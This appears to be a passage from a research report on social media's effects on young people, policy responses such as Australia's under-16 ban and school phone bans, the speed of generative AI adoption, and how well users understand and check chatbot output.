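In a 2022 study of British data, Orben, Przybylski and colleagues found that girls who used social media more at ages 11 to 13 were somewhat less satisfied with life a year later. The same pattern appeared in boys at 14 and 15, and in both sexes at 19. An average over all teenagers could hide effects like these.

### What experiments found

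The best evidence that social media affects mental health comes from Facebook's early growth. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then at other American colleges in stages. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin matched those dates to a health survey that students were already answering. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just gained access to Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that didn't have it yet.

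Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile of poor mental health to about the 53rd. The economists estimated that this was about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job. Reports of severe depression rose by about 7 percent and reports of anxiety disorders by about 20 percent. The results suggested that students felt worse because they compared themselves with others.

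The study is persuasive evidence about those students but weaker evidence about a 13-year-old today, because early Facebook had no algorithmic video feed and students used it on computers.

Experiments in which people give up a platform also suggest that social media use lowers well-being. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) studied more than 1,600 American Facebook users and paid a random subset to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 elections. Those who deactivated reported well-being about 0.09 standard deviations higher, became less politically polarized and knew less about the news. A much larger experiment before the 2020 election, with about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,600 Instagram users, found that deactivation improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Instagram benefit seemed to come mostly from women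 under 25.

Przybylski and Matti Vuorre also compared Facebook's spread in 72 countries with the well-being of nearly a million people and found no sign that it made them unhappier. The study used national averages, which could easily miss harm to young girls.

These experiments studied adults, and each participant left a platform that their friends still used. Haidt's claim is about what happens when a whole peer group leaves. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing this by asking more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on quitting for four weeks. On average, they wanted $59 to give up TikTok alone, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college to give it up. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. Many students evidently used the apps partly because others did, which is good evidence for the trap Haidt describes, though not for his account of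 depression.

Social media probably makes some users slightly unhappier and a minority much unhappier. The evidence does not show that it caused most of the rise in teenage depression.

### Orben's cycle of technology panics

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), Orben argues that people reacted in much the same way to earlier media. A 1941 study of American children reported that more than half were severely addicted to radio crime dramas and horror films. Novels, comics, television and video games each caused similar alarm.

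Orben divides the cycle into four stages. First, adults notice that young people have taken up an unfamiliar technology and blame it for problems that already worried them. Second, politicians want to respond but lack evidence, so they ask scientists for answers and fund their research. Third, the scientists start from scratch, because without a general theory of how media affect children they cannot apply earlier findings about radio or television. They ask how many hours children spend on the new medium and whether those children are worse off. Fourth, good answers take years, and before they arrive, worry about a newer technology has replaced the old one.

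Collingridge hoped that people could learn about a new technology from similar ones. Orben thinks this is possible, but that media researchers have not organized themselves to do it.

Past panics are weak evidence that the present one is mistaken. People also worried about cars and teenage vaping, with good reason. Social media differs from radio in ways that might matter, since it shows each child different material and lets strangers contact them. Orben's stronger point is that research lags behind the technology. If a careful study takes five years and a platform changes its feed every few months, the evidence will always describe an older product. In 2025 Orben and Nathan Matias proposed that when a technology changes that quickly, regulators should act on less evidence than scientists usually demand.

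### Australia's minimum age of 16

While the dispute continued, Australia restricted children's access to social media. Since December 10, 2025, ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take "reasonable steps" to keep Australians under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalties. The government could cite a study it had commissioned in support of the law. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026) reports that, in this study, about 70 percent of the children aged 10 to 15 who used social media had seen harmful content and about 14 percent had experienced grooming behavior. These figures show that children encounter dangers online, but they do not show how many would encounter fewer without an account.

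Companies had removed access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts in Australia by mid-December, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, a release from eSafety, the national online safety regulator. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports the results of a survey of the same 803 children just before the law and about three months after it.

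| Children aged 10 to 15, and their parents | Before (%) | After three months (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Child had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4 | 42.1 |
| Child had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9 | 81.5 |
| Child agreed that most kids their age use social media | 85.1 | 74.0 |
| Child agreed that kids without it are missing out | 43.3 | 36.3 |
| Parent did not know of the child's recent use | 23.3 | 33.3 |

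The number of children with accounts fell by about a fifth, but use fell by only about 5 percent. Many platforms work without an account, and children can borrow someone else's.

The survey suggests a much smaller drop in children's accounts than the 4.7 million removals would imply. Its figures for each platform add up to about 1.36 accounts per child before the law and 1.10 afterwards. Australia has roughly two million children of these ages, so the drop amounts to about half a million accounts. Many of the removed accounts must have been dormant, duplicate, held by people outside the age range, or soon replaced.

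Children who kept their social media accounts mostly did not need clever tricks to do so. Half said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age, and 18 percent said it had estimated their age incorrectly. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* describes platforms that let children repeat the same age check until they passed. The regulator has some interest in blaming the companies, but what the children said supports the regulator's findings.

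An independent study found even less change. Barnes and colleagues followed 408 Australians aged 12 to 16 and used a regression discontinuity design to compare those just under 16 with those just over. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so a sudden difference in use at age 16 would probably come from the law. Barnes and colleagues found no clear difference. More than 85 percent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts.

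The study could have missed a sizable effect. The researchers planned for about 450 participants, enough to detect a drop in daily use from 90 percent to 45 percent. Outside the main analysis, daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16. This hints that the law had some effect. The design would also miss any effect that spreads through friendships, because 15- and 16-year-olds share friends.

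Neither study has yet found the benefits Australia wanted. Most children told the regulator that their well-being had changed little or not at all, and they used messaging apps and online games more often. AAP's *'A bit messy': jury still out on child social media ban* found little sign of a fall in cyberbullying or image-based abuse after six months. But more than 80 percent of children still use the platforms, so these results don't show how living without social media would affect them.

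Beliefs about what is normal changed more than behavior did. The share of parents who thought accounts were common among their child's friends fell from 73 to 60 percent, and the share who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 23 to 17 percent. If these changes last, the law could weaken the trap even where age checks fail. However, the survey had no comparison group, and publicity about the law may have changed what parents reported as much as what they believed. More parents also did not know about their child's use, which is a drawback because parents can't help with a problem they don't know about.

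Enforcement has been slow. MLex (2026) reported in August that the regulator had told a Senate inquiry it was unlikely to beat the companies in court because it could not compel them to hand over key documents. Parliament has since given the regulator that power. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix, 2026), relaying an interview with Bloomberg, reported that the maximum fine has risen from A$49.5 million to A$109.2 million and that the communications minister, Anika Wells, expects to take five platforms to the Federal Court.

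Other governments are copying the law before anyone knows whether it works. In June 2026, Britain announced plans for an age limit of 16, and France's National Assembly has voted for one of 15.

### School phone bans

Schools can enforce a ban more easily than countries can because teachers see the phones. By late 2025, more than half of American states had laws or policies restricting phones in schools.

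The clearest benefits of phone bans are academic but modest. In a trial with about 17,000 students at ten Indian colleges, Sungu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned some students to hand in their phones before class. Those students' grades rose by 0.086 standard deviations, and weaker students gained most. Figlio and Özek (2025) studied a large school district in Florida, where test scores rose by about one percentile in the second year of a ban. Suspensions also rose at first, particularly among Black students, as schools began punishing pupils who broke the ban.

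Evidence on mental health is weaker. Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English secondary schools, 20 of which restricted phones. Pupils at the restrictive schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during the school day, but they didn't use them less overall or have better mental well-being. They apparently made up some of the time at home. A Norwegian study by Sara Abrahamsson found that after middle schools banned phones, bullying fell and girls made fewer visits to specialists for psychological problems. The English study can't rule out a benefit, because the schools had chosen their own policies and the researchers compared them at only one point in time. Still, schools have better grounds for banning phones to improve learning than to improve mental health.

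### Lawsuits over addictive design

American law protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, so lawyers for children and states sued over product design, including endless scrolling, autoplaying videos and notifications. They argued that the companies had built these features to keep young people online despite knowing the risks. Some of their evidence came from inside Meta, which owns Instagram. Its researchers had told colleagues that a third of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse.

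Juries began holding social media companies responsible for harm to young users in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and Google's YouTube responsible for the depression and anxiety of a 20-year-old woman who had used their products compulsively since early childhood. It awarded her $6 million, with Meta to pay 70 percent, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child safety case, TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million* notes. A judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict in June, and ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July.

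The largest case ended within days of opening. On August 26, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add stronger protections for children to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that in October the company settled with another teenager during a trial over depression and eating disorders. A $25 billion verdict in New Mexico that month concerned privacy.

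None of this settles the scientific dispute. A jury can find that a product harmed one person even if the average effect on teenagers is zero, and a company may settle to avoid a larger loss. The $17 billion is roughly one month of Meta's 2025 revenue. The promised design changes may matter more than the money, but nobody has yet measured their effects.

### Teaching people to spot false news

Researchers have tested user literacy more directly against misinformation than against any other social media problem. In 2017 Facebook showed users in 14 countries tips for spotting false news, such as checking the web address and looking for other reports of the same story. Guess and colleagues (2020) gave versions of these tips to random groups in the United States and India, then asked them to rate the accuracy of true and false headlines.

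Among about 4,900 Americans, the tips cut the share who thought a false headline was accurate from 32 percent to 24 percent. Discernment, the gap between people's ratings of mainstream and false headlines, grew by 26.5 percent. It grew by 17.5 percent among well-educated Indians surveyed online, but did not grow in a mostly rural part of northern India where few people used social media. Several weeks later, the American effect was smaller but still measurable, while the effect among the Indians surveyed online had disappeared.

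A second method, the accuracy prompt, is based on the idea that people can often recognize a false story but don't stop to think before they share it. Pennycook, Rand and colleagues sent a private message to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to unreliable right-wing sites, asking them to judge the accuracy of one unrelated headline. The news sources these users shared over the next 24 hours were slightly more reliable. Across 20 survey experiments with 26,863 people, Pennycook and Rand (2022) found that accuracy prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by about 10 percent. When Roozenbeek and colleagues repeated one of the experiments, they found no effect in the first round of data and a small effect after adding a second round.

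Inoculation teaches people to recognize manipulation techniques before they encounter them. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) made 90-second cartoons about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices, which worked well in online experiments. When the researchers ran two of the cartoons as YouTube advertisements and questioned 22,632 people within a day, viewers were about 5 percentage points better at naming the technique in a sample post. Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit of videos can last about a month, fades as people forget them, and lasts longer with reminders.

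A literacy campaign can also make people doubt true stories. Hoes and colleagues (2024) found this in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and the tips tested by Guess and colleagues also slightly lowered belief in mainstream headlines. Suppose tips stop 8 in 100 people from believing each false headline but make 2 in 100 doubt each true one. Total errors then fall only if more than a fifth of the headlines people see are false, and for most people the real share is far lower.

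The people who see the most false news are also few and hard to reach. During the 2016 election, 1 percent of the American Twitter users Grinberg and colleagues studied accounted for 80 percent of exposure to fake news sources. A tip sheet sent to everyone mostly reaches people who don't need it. These trials did better than the seat-belt advertisements of the 1970s, which had no effect. But a short lesson must be repeated often to keep even a small effect.

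### The four dates for social media

| Date | Year | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Common use | 2006 | More than one in ten American adults used social networking sites |
| Documented harm | 2022, disputed | Study of Facebook's arrival at colleges |
| First binding national rule | 2000 | US children's privacy law took effect |
| Decline | None in use; 2022 or later for depression | Federal survey of teenagers |

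A stricter test of common use, such as use by half of American adults, would move that date five years later, to 2011. The rule came first only because it dealt with personal data. If we count only rules about who may use the platforms, the first came in 2025, in Australia rather than the United States.

When harm was documented depends on which side is right. Haidt and Twenge would put the date earlier, in the mid-2010s, when social media's association with depression became clear. Odgers could accept the college study and still say that nobody has documented serious harm to teenagers in general.

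The decline is disputed for the same reason. The share of American teenagers with a major depressive episode fell from about 20 percent in 2021 to 15.4 percent in 2024, although nearly all of them still used social media. That fall is hard to explain if social media was the main cause of the earlier rise, unless the pandemic had temporarily pushed the figure up. The 2024 rate was still almost twice the 2010 rate.

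## How fast people have taken up generative AI

The share of American adults using social networking sites took six years to rise from 7 percent to half. Generative AI reached half of working-age Americans about two and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The most regular figures come from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a series by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming. It uses the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions Americans aged 18 to 64 online every quarter. It counts anyone who reports using generative AI, at work or elsewhere, however rarely. Two companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Use Last Week Outside of Work*, cover narrower kinds of use.

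| Quarter | Any use (% of adults 18–64) | Use for work (% of employed) | Use outside work in the past week (% of adults 18–64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, third | 44.6 | 33.3 | 28.7 |
| 2025, first | 48.0 | 32.7 | 34.4 |
| 2025, third | 54.5 | 37.4 | 41.9 |
| 2026, first | 57.9 | 43.4 | 44.6 |
| 2026, second | 61.8 | 45.2 | 47.9 |

Generative AI use became more regular as well as more common over these seven quarters. The share of people who used it at all grew by 38 percent, while weekly use outside work grew by 67 percent.

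Pew found in 2025 that 34 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT, about double the share in 2023. Generative AI was therefore in common use by 2023 at the latest, by the same one-in-ten standard applied to e-cigarettes and social media.

### Comparison with the PC and the internet

In 1984 the federal government's monthly labor survey began asking Americans whether they used a computer, and it later asked about the internet. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) copied the wording of those questions in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. They counted the years from each technology's first mass-market product, which they took to be the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995 and ChatGPT in 2022.

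Two years after ChatGPT's launch, nearly 40 percent of working-age adults used generative AI. The internet took about five years to reach that level and the PC about twelve, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), the St. Louis Fed's summary of the first results. The version later published in *Management Science* raises the late-2024 figure to 45 percent.

Most of AI's lead over the PC came from use outside work. In the 2024 estimates, 27 percent of workers used AI for their jobs after two years, compared with 25 percent who used a computer for theirs after three years. Outside work, the figures were 34 percent for AI and 5 percent for the PC.

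The comparison depends on the starting dates, which Bick and colleagues say they chose partly by asking ChatGPT. Counting from 1977, when three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale, would make the PC look even slower. For AI, Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* considers starting in 2020 with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which would add two years. AI would then have taken about four years to reach 45 percent, only slightly faster than the internet. Counting from the first language models could even suggest that AI took decades to spread. But few people outside the industry had used a language model before ChatGPT, so 2022 is the better starting date for measuring how long ordinary users have had to learn about these models.

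In The Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, Deming attributes the speed to the fact that AI runs on personal computers and the internet. A family in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, and early internet users needed a modem and a subscription. By 2022 most Americans already had a device and a connection, and ChatGPT was free to try, so it rated very high on what Rogers called trialability.

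Cheap access also makes adoption a weaker sign of value. People who bought a PC must have expected to get a lot of use from it, but trying a free chatbot takes only a few minutes. New users can start without a salesperson, a manual or a course, any of which might have taught them about the product's faults.

### Education gaps in Europe

In the United States, about 40 percent of workers with at least a bachelor's degree used AI for their jobs in 2024, twice the share among other workers. The pattern among early PC users in 1984 was very similar.

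In Europe, AI seems to have reached people with less education sooner than the internet did. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, matched each country's rate of AI use in 2025 to the year when internet use there was about as common. In Spain, for example, 37.9 percent of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in 2025, and 36.6 percent used the internet in 2003.

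| Spain | All (%) | Low education (%) | High education (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, 2003 | 36.6 | 14.9 | 71.2 | 56.3 |
| Generative AI, 2025 | 37.9 | 20.2 | 50.6 | 30.4 |

Across the 16 countries that could be matched, the median gap was 28.6 percentage points for AI and 56.4 points for the internet. The gap was smaller for AI in every country except North Macedonia, where the two gaps were almost equal.

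The true difference is probably smaller than these medians suggest. More Europeans have degrees now than in the 2000s, and after Watanabe adjusted for this, the AI gap was only about 10 or 11 points smaller than the internet gap in the seven or eight countries where the comparison was possible. The low-education group also includes teenagers still at school, who use AI heavily. Countries that took up the internet early, such as Germany and Sweden, were excluded because they had no matching year. Even so, the people with the least schooling do not appear to be waiting as long for AI as they did for the internet. The gap in use does not measure who understands AI's faults.

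### How far adoption could go

A simple projection uses the logistic curve from the start of the report and assumes that everyone will eventually use generative AI, so the ceiling K is 100 percent. On a logistic curve with this ceiling, the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant rate. The ratio was 44.6/55.4, or 0.81, in the third quarter of 2024 and 61.8/38.2, or 1.62, in the second quarter of 2026. It doubled in 1.75 years, so the slope r is ln(2)/1.75, or about 0.40 per year.

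At 80 percent adoption, the ratio of users to non-users is 80/20, or 4. The ratio would take ln(4/1.62)/0.40, or about 2.3 years, to rise from 1.62 to 4, which would put 80 percent adoption in the third quarter of 2028.

Extending the same curve backwards gives 29 percent adoption in the quarter when ChatGPT came out, which cannot be right. Real adoption must have risen faster at first and slower afterwards than this curve. One possible reason is a lower ceiling on adoption. The table below shows logistic curves with different ceilings that all pass through the same two survey results.

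| Ceiling (%) | Curve's value for the third quarter of 2025 (survey: 54.5%) | Projection for the third quarter of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54.5% | 80% |
| 80 | 55.1% | 74% |
| 70 | 56.1% | 69% |

The curves differ by less than two points in 2025, too little for a survey of about 5,000 people to distinguish them reliably, but by 11 points in 2028. The recent data show no slowdown, since the 3.9-point rise in the second quarter of 2026 was the largest in the series.

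Survey responses from non-users give some reason to expect use to level off at a lower share of adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February, found that about half never used chatbots. Roughly seven in ten of these non-users thought they were unlikely to start within 12 months, and 40 percent of all non-users were "not at all likely" to. If all seven in ten stayed away permanently, use could not exceed about 64 percent of adults. If only the 40 percent did, the limit would be about 80 percent.

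Six in ten non-users said lack of interest was a major reason for not using chatbots, making it the most common one. Fewer than a third said not knowing how to use one was a major reason, so lessons would not persuade most non-users to start.

People who don't plan to start using generative AI in the coming year may still change their minds later. Twenty years after their mass-market launches, the PC had reached 66 percent of Americans and the internet 75 percent, and the internet later reached about 90 percent. Pew's results are also compatible with another year of fast growth. About 21 percent of non-users thought they were likely to start. They make up nearly 11 percent of all adults, which is close to the rise of about 10 points that the Real-Time Population Survey recorded over the latest year.

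### Why surveys disagree

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from late 2025 that produced very different figures for AI use at work.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's business survey | Firms of all sizes | Share of firms using AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Share of workers using generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
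| Atlanta Fed's survey of executives | Senior leaders of firms | Share of workers employed at firms that use AI | 78% |

Estimates of AI adoption disagree partly because some count firms and others count workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of workers. Suppose, with invented adoption rates, that 80 percent of these large firms use AI and 15 percent of all others do. Then 16 percent of firms would use AI, but those firms would employ about half of all workers.

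Allen thinks these differences in what each survey counts and whom it samples explain most of the variation. They probably explain less of the gap between the two business surveys. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighted the Census results by employment, and the figure rose only from 18 to 32 percent, still 46 points below the other survey's estimate of roughly the same thing.

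The wording of survey questions must account for some of the remaining difference. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. When it asked about "any of its business functions" instead, the figure for manufacturers more than doubled. Executives may also feel pressure to report that they use AI.

The Census survey probably misses much informal use. Bonney and colleagues found that firms reporting any AI use by their workers employed 41 percent of the workforce. In the household survey, 41 percent of workers used AI themselves. Both figures could be right only if nearly everyone at those firms used AI, or if many people used it at firms that reported no use. Surveys of individuals are therefore the better guide to how many people are exposed to AI's faults.

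Surveys of individuals also differ, but by less. Half of the 23,717 employees Gallup surveyed in February 2026 used AI at work, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce as daily adoption hits record* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* notes that this counts any use over a year. Estimates of daily use at work agree much better, at 13 percent in Gallup's survey and 12 percent in the Real-Time Population Survey three months earlier.

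Pew's figure of 49 percent covers all adults, including those over 64, who use chatbots least. The Real-Time Population Survey, which excluded that age group, found 57.9 percent in the same quarter.

| Age | Use chatbots (%) |
|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66 |
| 30–49 | 61 |
| 50–64 | 42 |
| 65 and over | 23 |

The average for the three younger groups, weighted by their approximate sizes, is about 56 percent, so the two surveys nearly agree. Neither figure includes everyone who relies on AI output. Six in ten adults told Pew they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which appear even when the user hasn't asked for a chatbot.

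### How often people use it

About a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, according to Gottfried and colleagues, including 12 percent who use them several times a day and 4 percent almost constantly. That would mean about half of all users are daily users. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that only a quarter of generative AI users use it every day, though nearly 90 percent use it every week. The figures may differ because some people who think of themselves as daily users did not use it on all of the past seven days.

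OpenAI reported more than 300 million weekly ChatGPT users worldwide in December 2024. In September 2026, its *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's total at 1.2 billion. The United States has about 340 million people, so most of the new users must live elsewhere. Alphabet announced in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The two totals cannot be added because many people use both.

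Workers in most occupations use generative AI, but for most tasks, only a minority of the workers who perform them use it. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), another study by Bick, Blandin and Deming, covers nearly 14,000 workers surveyed between August 2025 and May 2026. The economists asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they performed and which ones AI regularly helped with. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least one worker in five used AI. But at least half the workers who performed a task used AI for it in fewer than 3 percent of tasks, and that share did not exceed 70 percent for any task.

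Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did. If that pattern reflects learning, people will use AI for more tasks as they gain experience. The share of all work hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent between 2024 and 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. That share grew by about half, faster than the number of users did.

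### Does AI spread slowly where errors are costly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI will take decades to transform most fields. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) compares AI to electricity, which was enormously important but changed factories and homes gradually. In slides based on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies build products with it, individuals start using them, and finally organizations and laws adapt.

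Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model mainly speeds up the first. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities advance quickly. They expect the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous. Two of their examples, described in Prospect, are hospital tools for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which have often failed in real use, and self-driving cars, which took longer than expected because roads present so many unusual situations.

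The 2026 data partly support them. Given the work they do, one would expect about 61 percent of medical secretaries to use AI, but only 16.8 percent do. Use is also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and for checking documents for accuracy and compliance. Equitable Growth points to privacy rules and the consequences of errors as reasons.

Other jobs fit the argument badly. About 80 percent of personal financial advisers and 85 percent of information security analysts use AI, and people who research laws and legal precedents use it more than their tasks would predict. A mistake in any of these jobs can seriously harm a client. These workers may differ from medical secretaries in having more freedom to use AI. A hospital controls the systems that hold its patients' records, whereas a lawyer or an adviser can often open a chatbot without asking anyone. The risk of serious errors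 seems to slow adoption mainly where someone other than the user decides whether to allow AI.

In the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, firms with no plans to use AI most often said that it did not apply to their business. Roughly 20 percent had safety concerns.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about dependence is better supported. A worker who asks a chatbot to tidy an email counts as a user, but the firm would lose little if the chatbot disappeared. Bonney and colleagues report that 57 percent of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer functions. Executives in seven countries told researchers in mid-2026 that they expected only a net 4 percent of firms to start using AI within three years.

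It is much less clear whether deep use will take decades. If the share of work hours assisted by AI keeps growing by about 28 percent a year, as it has since 2024, it will reach a quarter of all hours around the start of 2032. If it rises by the same number of percentage points each year, it will get there in about 2041. Two years of data are not enough to tell which projection is closer.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor use the point to play down its effects. The objection has some force for the safety of individual users. A hospital may spend years testing a diagnostic tool before a doctor relies on it, but its patients can ask a chatbot about their symptoms right away and act on a wrong answer without any change in how the hospital works. Some already ask chatbots for medical advice.

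## What users understand about AI, and whether training helps

By 2026 nearly all American adults had heard of AI and a majority thought they understood its basics, but on average they judged fewer than half of 12 simple statements about it correctly. Surveys often report three different things as "AI literacy". Awareness is whether people have heard of the technology, and self-rated confidence is how well they think they understand or use it. Tested knowledge, the only direct measure of user literacy, is how well they answer questions that have a right answer.

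### Awareness, confidence and tested knowledge

Awareness of chatbots has little room left to grow. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 44 percent of adults had heard a lot about them and 43 percent a little. Confidence in using them was lower. Among chatbot users, 37 percent were extremely or very confident in their ability, 46 percent were somewhat confident and 16 percent had little or no confidence.

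The best recent test of what users understand is Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults. In it, 59 percent of Americans said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50 percent in late 2024. But when all respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, their average score was 48 percent. Daily users averaged 49 percent, though 82 percent of them said they understood the basics.

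A score of 48 percent may be better than guessing, even though a coin toss would average about 50. In a 2024 version with eight statements, described by Schumann, people could also answer "not sure", which earned no credit. If the 2026 test worked the same way, some of the lost points came from "not sure" answers rather than wrong ones. The sample came from an online panel of volunteers and was not random, though the researchers reweighted it to match the population.

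In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, surveyed 2,301 adults. Their answers, reanalyzed in *How do people think AI works?* (2026), show which facts about AI people miss.

| Question | Correct answer | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text | 86% |
| How does AI learn to write? | It reads huge amounts of text | 39% |
| What is AI doing when it answers? | Guessing which words come next | 28% |
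| What is a hallucination? | The AI makes something up | 51% |

The third question had four possible answers, so random guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time. The most popular answer, chosen by 45 percent, was that the AI looks up the exact answer in a database. People who believe this have less reason to check what a chatbot tells them. Regular users did no better on this question than everyone else (27 percent), and users were slightly less likely than non-users to know what a hallucination was.

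Knowing the vocabulary matters less, because a person can use a chatbot safely without knowing the name for the kind of program behind it. YouGov found in April 2026 that only 41 percent of daily users could say that "LLM" stands for "large language model."

Self-ratings of AI literacy are almost useless as a substitute for a test. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that had measured both in the same people, 2,765 German-speaking adults in all. The correlation was 0.055 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.16, so self-ratings explained about 0.3 percent of the variation in test scores. All three studies came from one research program, and one contains an unexplained inconsistency in its statistics. But two objective tests of AI knowledge correlated with each other at almost 0.6, so the tests were probably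 not just measuring noise.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, found a similar pattern among 288 teachers in Taiwan, whose self-ratings correlated only weakly with their test scores. Some teachers overestimated their AI literacy and others underestimated it. One self-rating item asked whether they were "always cautious about the misuse of AI technology", which almost anyone might claim. A test item asked which of four classroom tasks called for a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. The correct answer was brainstorming new costume designs for a video game.

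Self-rating forms can also confuse respondents. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how 121 people relied on AI advisers, 12 percent of participants agreed that they were never alert to privacy and security issues. Some people probably misread this item, because it was the only one worded negatively and answers to it barely matched answers to the others.

The tests themselves have faults. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) gives a sample question whose correct answer is that generative AI does not have a deep understanding of what it produces. Philosophers and computer scientists still argue about that, and a user could take either side and still check the AI's every answer carefully. The same study had more success with questions set in realistic work situations, where scores correlated well with how American naval trainees did in a practical competition.

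### How often people check

The most widely quoted figures on unchecked AI use come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. In the survey, 66 percent of employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56 percent said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). These figures count employees, so they don't measure what share of AI answers goes unchecked or whether AI caused more mistakes than it prevented.

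In the same survey, 61 percent of respondents, and 53 percent of employees, had received no AI training, yet 55 percent of respondents thought they could evaluate the accuracy of an AI's responses. The fieldwork ended in January 2025, so the answers reflect experience with 2024 models. KPMG, which sells advice on managing AI, helped pay for the study, but the university team did the research independently.

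Newer American surveys suggest that the habit persists. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of adults had acted on an AI answer without checking it in the previous week. Some of those answers surely didn't need checking, since a recipe suggestion, for example, carries little risk. A person who checked everything would also save no time by using AI. Checking is hard, too, and only one adult in five in AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate.

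Unlike surveys, experiments can separate sensible trust from over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when the user should have checked or rejected it, because experimenters know which answers are wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in which the intuitive answer is wrong, and secretly controlled whether an optional chatbot was right. In their first experiment, access to a correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points over working alone, and access to a faulty one lowered it by 15. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it misled them. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved their scores, but faulty advice still lowered them.

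In a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), doctors trained in AI still scored lower on diagnostic reasoning when a chatbot gave them faulty advice. The 44 doctors, recruited in Pakistan, had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

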